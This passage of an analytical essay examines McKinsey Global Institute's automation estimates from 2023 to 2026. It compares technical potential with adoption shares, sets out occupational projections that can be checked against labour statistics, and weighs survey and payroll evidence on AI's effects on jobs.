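### Thirty percent by 2030, 48 percent by 2035

Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues (2024), in *A new future of work*, compared the United States with ten European countries. Their US figures build on Ellingrud's, so their 30 percent is the 2023 result rounded and is not independent confirmation of it. They also extended the midpoint scenario to 2035, when the US share reaches 48 percent.

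That is a rise of 18 points in five years, or 3.6 points a year. At that pace, a two-year delay in adoption would lower the 2030 figure by about 7 points, nearly as much as including generative AI raised it in the 2023 estimate. A low share in 2030 could therefore mean that MGI was wrong about automation, or only that adoption came two years later than it forecast.

For Europe, the midpoint scenario implied 12 million occupational transitions by 2030, about twice the pace before the pandemic. Hazan and colleagues doubted that Europe could change that fast, so they added a slower scenario with 8.5 million. They made no such adjustment for the United States, where the midpoint implied about 1.5 million transitions a year, fewer than the 1.9 million a year between 2016 and 2019 or the 2.9 million a year during the pandemic.

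Ellingrud's 12 million transitions sound like an upheaval, but they amount to slower occupational change than Americans went through in the late 2010s.

### Why 57 percent is not a fall from 62

The McKinsey Global Institute published *Agents, robots, and us* in November 2025. Michael Chui and Anu Madgavkar, who both worked on the 2023 report, are among its seven authors. Ellingrud is not an author of this report or its European sequel of May 2026, and MGI lists her only as a director in both.

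MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours, 44 percent with agents and 13 percent with robots. It defines both terms very broadly. An "agent" is any machine that does nonphysical work, including ordinary software without AI, so the 44 percent is not an estimate of what AI agents in the usual sense could do.

The 2023 counterpart of the 57 percent figure is the technical potential of 62 percent. The 29.5 percent figure is an adoption share, so comparing it with 57 percent makes it look as if automation doubled in two years. Using the 62 percent figure instead, technical potential seems to have fallen by five percentage points while AI was improving quickly, which would be odd.

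A note under MGI's chart explains most of the gap. Because experts disagree about what machines can already do, even present-day technical potential has an early and a late scenario. The 57 percent figure is from the late scenario, and the early scenario gives 65 percent. The 2023 figures were midpoints, according to a footnote in McKinsey's *Don’t ask me, AI just work here*, which charts US technical potential by occupation. Ellingrud and colleagues very probably calculated their 62 percent the same way. The midpoint of 57 and 65 is 61, so the like-for-like change is about one point, which two years of change in the workforce could easily explain.

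Even so, the estimate changed surprisingly little. One reason is that the 57 percent describes the technology of 2024, before most of the systems that people now use at work. Another is the kind of work that remains. Work that needs no physical ability makes up 65 percent of hours. Agents could do 44 percentage points of that, and much of the rest depends on sensing what other people feel or intend. Physical work makes up the other 35 percent, and robots could do only 13 points of it. According to MGI, most humanoid robots run for two to four hours on a charge and cost $150,000 to $500,000 each, and the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for employers to buy them in large numbers.

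In May 2026 the McKinsey Global Institute put technical potential in ten European countries at 58 percent, also in the late scenario, and repeated the US figure of 57 percent.

In 2017 journalists had turned MGI's estimates into predictions of mass job loss. This time the press erred toward reassurance. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, correctly told *Fortune*'s readers that 57 percent measures technical potential. But MGI had not explained any such thing as the headline promises, because it treated the number of future jobs as outside the scope of its research. It wrote that, on past experience, employment was "likely to evolve rather than contract", and added that AI might not follow the pattern. Lichtenberg kept the first half and left out the second. (*Fortune* disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first draft.)

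### The new adoption share for 2030

In a sidebar about economic value, MGI assumes that machines will take over roughly 27 percent of current US work hours by 2030, ranging from 20 percent in health care to 31 percent in manufacturing. Like the earlier 29.5 percent, the 27 percent is a midpoint between early and late scenarios.

| Published | Region | Technical potential | Adoption share by 2030 |
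|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United States | 62% (probably midpoint) | 29.5% (midpoint) |
| May 2024 | United States | – | 30% (midpoint) |
| November 2025 | United States | 57% (late), 65% (early) | about 27% (midpoint) |
| May 2026 | Ten European countries | 58% (late) | 15 to 25% (slower scenario to midpoint) |

A drop of two or three points is trivial compared with a range of more than fifty. The split between generative AI and older technology changed more. MGI values the automated hours at $2.9 trillion a year in wages and attributes $1.4 trillion of that, or 48 percent, to recent advances in generative AI. In the 2023 estimate, generative AI accounted for 8 of the 29.5 points, or 27 percent. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the newer one measures wages instead of hours and generative AI mostly affects well-paid work. Even so, the difference looks too big for wages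 alone to explain. Either MGI now expects older technology to automate less work, or it attributes to generative AI some work that it used to attribute to older technology.

The 2025 report has no new projections for occupations, total employment or productivity, so the projections from 2023 and 2024 are still the ones to test.

### Reasoning and creativity

In 2023, the experts estimated that machines would match the median person in some capabilities decades earlier than previously estimated. A chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* shows the date for logical reasoning moving from about 2043 to about 2023, and the date for creativity from about 2048 to about 2023. The experts expected machines to match the top quarter of people in every listed capability before 2040.

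In mathematics, AI passed that level long before 2040. At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model matched that score. The problems are new each year and contestants must write full proofs, so a high score takes some inventiveness as well as reasoning.

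The date forecast in 2023 for reasoning therefore holds up well, while the one forecast in 2017 was about twenty years too late. Creativity is harder to judge because finding a proof is only a narrow form of it. If anything, the experts were still too cautious in 2023 about how soon machines would outdo skilled people, at least in mathematics.

This affects the adoption share less than one might expect. MGI rates reasoning by what ordinary jobs require, and a system that can prove a theorem may still lack the customer file it needs to settle an insurance claim. Many activities also require capabilities that the experts expect later, such as social and emotional reasoning (about 2033) and coordination with several other people or machines (about 2035).

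### Headcounts and hours saved

McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares two of the firm's annual surveys. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the following year. In 2026, 14 percent reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Yet 39 percent of the 2026 respondents expected a reduction over the following year.

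The "forecasts" in that title come from the survey's respondents, not MGI. If respondents overestimate by as much as last time, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027. The survey also counts organizations rather than jobs, so a bank that cuts three jobs because of AI counts the same as one that cuts three thousand.

An organization can also keep its headcount steady while changing whom it hires. MGI noted in 2025 that hiring had reportedly slowed for entry-level programmers and analysts, whose tasks AI performs particularly well.

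Surveys of time saved come closest to what MGI's adoption share measures. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers in November 2024 how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. They wrote in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, equal to 1.4 percent of all workers' hours.

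In Ellingrud's late scenario, generative AI adds one percentage point to the adoption share by 2030. Workers surveyed in 2024 were already reporting time savings greater than that. People are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken them, and an hour saved is not quite the same as an hour automated. Still, the survey is decent evidence that the late scenario is too slow for generative AI. It doesn't show whether the midpoint scenario's 8 points or the early scenario's 15 are more accurate.

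Nearly 90 percent of companies have invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent report measurable gains. MGI suspects that the savings have not yet done more for employers because many have added AI to single tasks without reorganizing the work around it. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time saves her client little if the draft then waits a week for approval.

### What can be scored before 2030

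No statistical agency counts automated hours, so nobody will be able to look up the adoption share for 2030. Even with a perfect count, almost any outcome would fall within the range of 3.7 to 55.3 percent. The occupational projections provide a better test because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by occupation every year.

MGI's projections run from 2022 to 2030, so 2026 is the halfway point. On a straight line, half of each projected change would have happened by now:

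| US projection | Change by 2030 | Straight-line mark for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −1.6 million | −800,000 |
| Retail salespeople | −830,000 | −415,000 |
| Administrative assistants | −710,000 | −355,000 |
| Cashiers | −630,000 | −315,000 |
| STEM professionals | +1.8 million | +900,000 |
| Health aides, technicians and wellness workers | +3.5 million | +1.75 million |

These benchmarks are rough. Adoption in the model speeds up toward 2030, so smaller losses than these in 2026 would not count against MGI's forecast, but an increase in the number of clerks would.

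However, correctly predicting a decline in clerk and cashier jobs is only weak evidence of MGI's forecasting skill. Hazan and colleagues note that office support, sales, food service and production work all shrank between 2012 and 2022, so anyone who extended that trend would have predicted the same. MGI's forecasts improve on the trend only if they get the size of the losses right.

MGI made bolder projections for professional work, expecting STEM and creative jobs to grow even though generative AI adds more to automation in those groups than in almost any other. If either group has fewer jobs in 2030 than in 2022, MGI will have been wrong about how generative AI affects jobs, regardless of the adoption share.

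An occupation can grow even while AI takes over some of its tasks. MGI reports that the number of American radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, although radiology has seemed ready for automation for a decade. The Mayo Clinic expanded its radiology staff by more than half after 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on its images.

Productivity is also measurable. The 2023 report projected that it would grow by 3 to 4 percent a year through 2030 if displaced workers found new work quickly. Gurneet Singh Dandona, a co-author, called that "quite extraordinary" in TechRepublic's *Generative AI and the future of work*. If productivity grew by 2 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, it would have to grow by 4 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 to average even 3 percent. If growth fell short, the cause would be hard to identify, since it could be slow adoption or displaced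 workers ending up in less productive jobs.

### The pandemic, online shopping and interest rates

Even an accurate projection for cashiers would not show that AI had replaced them. Shoppers who order online need no cashier, and MGI's model includes the growth of online shopping as a separate cause of change. The pandemic also distorts the starting point, because restaurants and shops had not fully recovered by 2022. Some of their later hiring only restored jobs they had lost.

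Interest rates are the main complication for programmers. Software companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, when borrowing was nearly free. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate from close to zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Technology companies laid off many workers that year, when AI could still do only a small part of a programmer's job.

One way to separate these causes is to compare workers within the same company, since higher interest rates or weak sales affect the whole company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). After allowing for shocks to each company, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such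 decline.

That is better evidence of an AI effect than any national total, although a company short of money may also cut its junior programmers first. MGI's projections would not show the effect at all if experienced workers replaced the younger ones, because they don't break down each occupation by age.
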